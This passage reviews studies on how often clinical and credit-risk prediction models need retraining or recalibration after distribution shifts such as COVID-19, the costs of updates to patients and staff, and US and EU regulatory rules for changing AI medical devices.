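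The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.892 when it was retrained every three months and 0.893 when it was retrained every six months. The model also forecasts how many beds the hospital will need by adding up the patients' predicted risks. With about 62 actual admissions a day, the forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day without retraining, 4.5 with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly retraining. The paper's abstract swaps the quarterly and half-yearly bed errors. A direct comparison found no difference between the two schedules.

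Even the retrained versions became worse at forecasting beds over the years. Each retraining used all the data since 2016 with equal weight, so the newest patterns made up only a small share of the training data. Forecasts were worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten retraining schedules at Perth Children's Hospital, which admits about 38 patients a day from its emergency department. The study used 409,307 visits and simulated five years of use. Bed error here means the average size of the daily error, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out.

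| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.9 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between monthly and weekly retraining. This is a weaker result than the non-inferiority they claim, but a gap of 0.2 beds hardly matters in practice. Computing time did not matter much either, because each retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors.

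The schedules differed mainly in calibration. Between 2019 and 2024, the locked model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. Neither Perth study tested monthly recalibration without retraining, a simpler update that might have prevented most of the bed error.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies using data on 1.35 million loans, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a first model on loans issued before 2010, then tested the policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

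| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Update when triggered (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Recalibration corrected calibration almost as well as retraining, but only retraining improved the ranking of borrowers. Part of that improvement may come from more data, since the first model was trained on only two and a half years of loans. A single retraining achieved about 60% of the gain in AUROC.

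A lender should not expect the same results. Rahman and Tabassum derived the triggers from the same years they tested them on, so the triggered policy benefited from hindsight. All the updates also require the lender to know by January which of the previous year's loans will default. The lender can't know this for a loan issued in December, so a lender facing a sudden shift would have to rely on early signs such as missed payments.

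### When the change may be temporary

Whether to retrain depends partly on how long the new conditions will last. Changes made on purpose, such as new disease codes or a new laboratory machine, are usually permanent. A postponement of surgery should eventually end. Changes in staff habits are the hardest to judge, because precautions adopted in an emergency can become routine.

Only some of the changes in Munich reversed. According to Andonov and colleagues, emergencies fell back to 18.3% of cases in the months after the first wave, close to their share before the pandemic. But the share of patients without a recorded ASA score continued to fall, from 19.5% in the first wave to 15.1% by autumn 2021. In June 2020, the hospital therefore needed a model suited to both the old mix of patients and the new way of keeping records, and neither first-wave data nor older data alone matched both.

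Retraining after a temporary shift can cause errors similar in size to those from failing to retrain after a lasting one. In the earlier example of precautionary blood orders, the unchanged model predicted 130 deaths when 100 occurred. If the hospital retrains the model and staff then return to their old habits, the new model assigns patients with blood orders a risk of 2.2%, although their actual risk is 3% again. It predicts about 79 deaths when 100 occur.

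Small updates are preferable while it is uncertain how long the shift will last. A team can reverse a change to the model's intercept in minutes, whereas a refitted model has to be tested again. The team can prepare the larger update in the background and switch to it once the inputs have stayed at their new level for several months. It should keep every earlier version, with the exact data preparation each one needs, in case the old conditions return.

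An update also needs patients for testing. Ma and colleagues recommend setting aside a sample of current cases before updating begins. If the Munich hospital reserved half of its cases, at 11 deaths a month it would have about 33 deaths for the update after six months, enough to roughly correct the intercept but not to refit the model.

### What an update costs patients and staff

A neural network can lose what it learned from older cases if training continues only on new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long at each update, and they addressed it by stopping training earlier. Mixing old cases into the new data can also help.

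*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets for models that predict which weeks will bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Models trained on all past data had an average AUROC of about 0.65. Models trained on only the latest batch reached 0.61, no better than models that were never updated. A random sample of all past data, about as large as one batch, gave 0.64, so the range of cases mattered more than their number. The four datasets had 496 participants in total and were each divided into six batches, so a batch had only about 20 people on average. Larger hospitals may lose less by using recent data alone.

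Updates can also change predictions for individual patients while overall accuracy stays the same. In the same study, up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one retraining to the next. At 7%, 70 of every 1,000 patients would get a different answer although nothing about them had changed. Bilionis and colleagues also compared models that performed almost equally well, and two of them typically disagreed on 20–32% of cases. Before releasing an update, the team responsible for the model can count the switched predictions and ask clinicians to look at a sample of them.

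After a model is updated, staff have to relearn when to trust it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the model for each. The second diagnosis is not necessarily correct just because it came from the newer version. Hatherley cites research in which people working with a model became much less accurate after an update and recovered only as they got to know the new version.

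During a sudden shift, ward staff have little time to adjust to model updates. The team should announce each update with its date, the reason and a few example patients whose scores have changed, and avoid releasing several in quick succession. Changing only the model's intercept is easier to explain than refitting the model, because every patient's risk moves in the same direction and their ranking by risk stays the same.

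### Starting from a pretrained health-record model

A hospital may need to retrain less often if it starts from a large network pretrained on many patients' records. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, discussed earlier, compared such networks with ordinary regression on counts of recorded events. On tasks where performance declined over time, AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with the pretrained network and 7% with the regression.

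These results concern slow change at one institution. Pretraining can help a model recognise related diagnoses and treatments, but a network trained before 2020 could not have learned that an order for blood would become less informative in April 2020. A pretrained model could still make updating easier after a sudden shift, because the hospital would have to fit only a small final model on its own outcomes, though a fit based on 22 deaths would still be imprecise.

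### Rules on changing a medical model

Regulators also limit how quickly a company can change a model sold as a medical device. In the United States, the company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for authorisation. Under the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Bilionis and colleagues note that companies have reported retraining few authorised AI devices after release, so few companies seem to use this freedom so far.

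The plan for updating the model must be in place before a sudden shift occurs. It could allow the intercept to be re-estimated after a set number of events, or the model to be retrained with the same inputs on data from a stated period, and it could specify the test that the new version must pass. A change outside the plan, such as adding a laboratory test as an input, may need a new application, which could take longer than the shift lasts.

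The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification, and so needs no new assessment under the Act, if the company defined it in advance and it was part of the original assessment and technical documentation. The Act's assessment duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. They were originally set to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Until they apply, the EU's medical device rules govern such updates, and a company may need approval from its certification body before releasing a change that could affect safety or performance.
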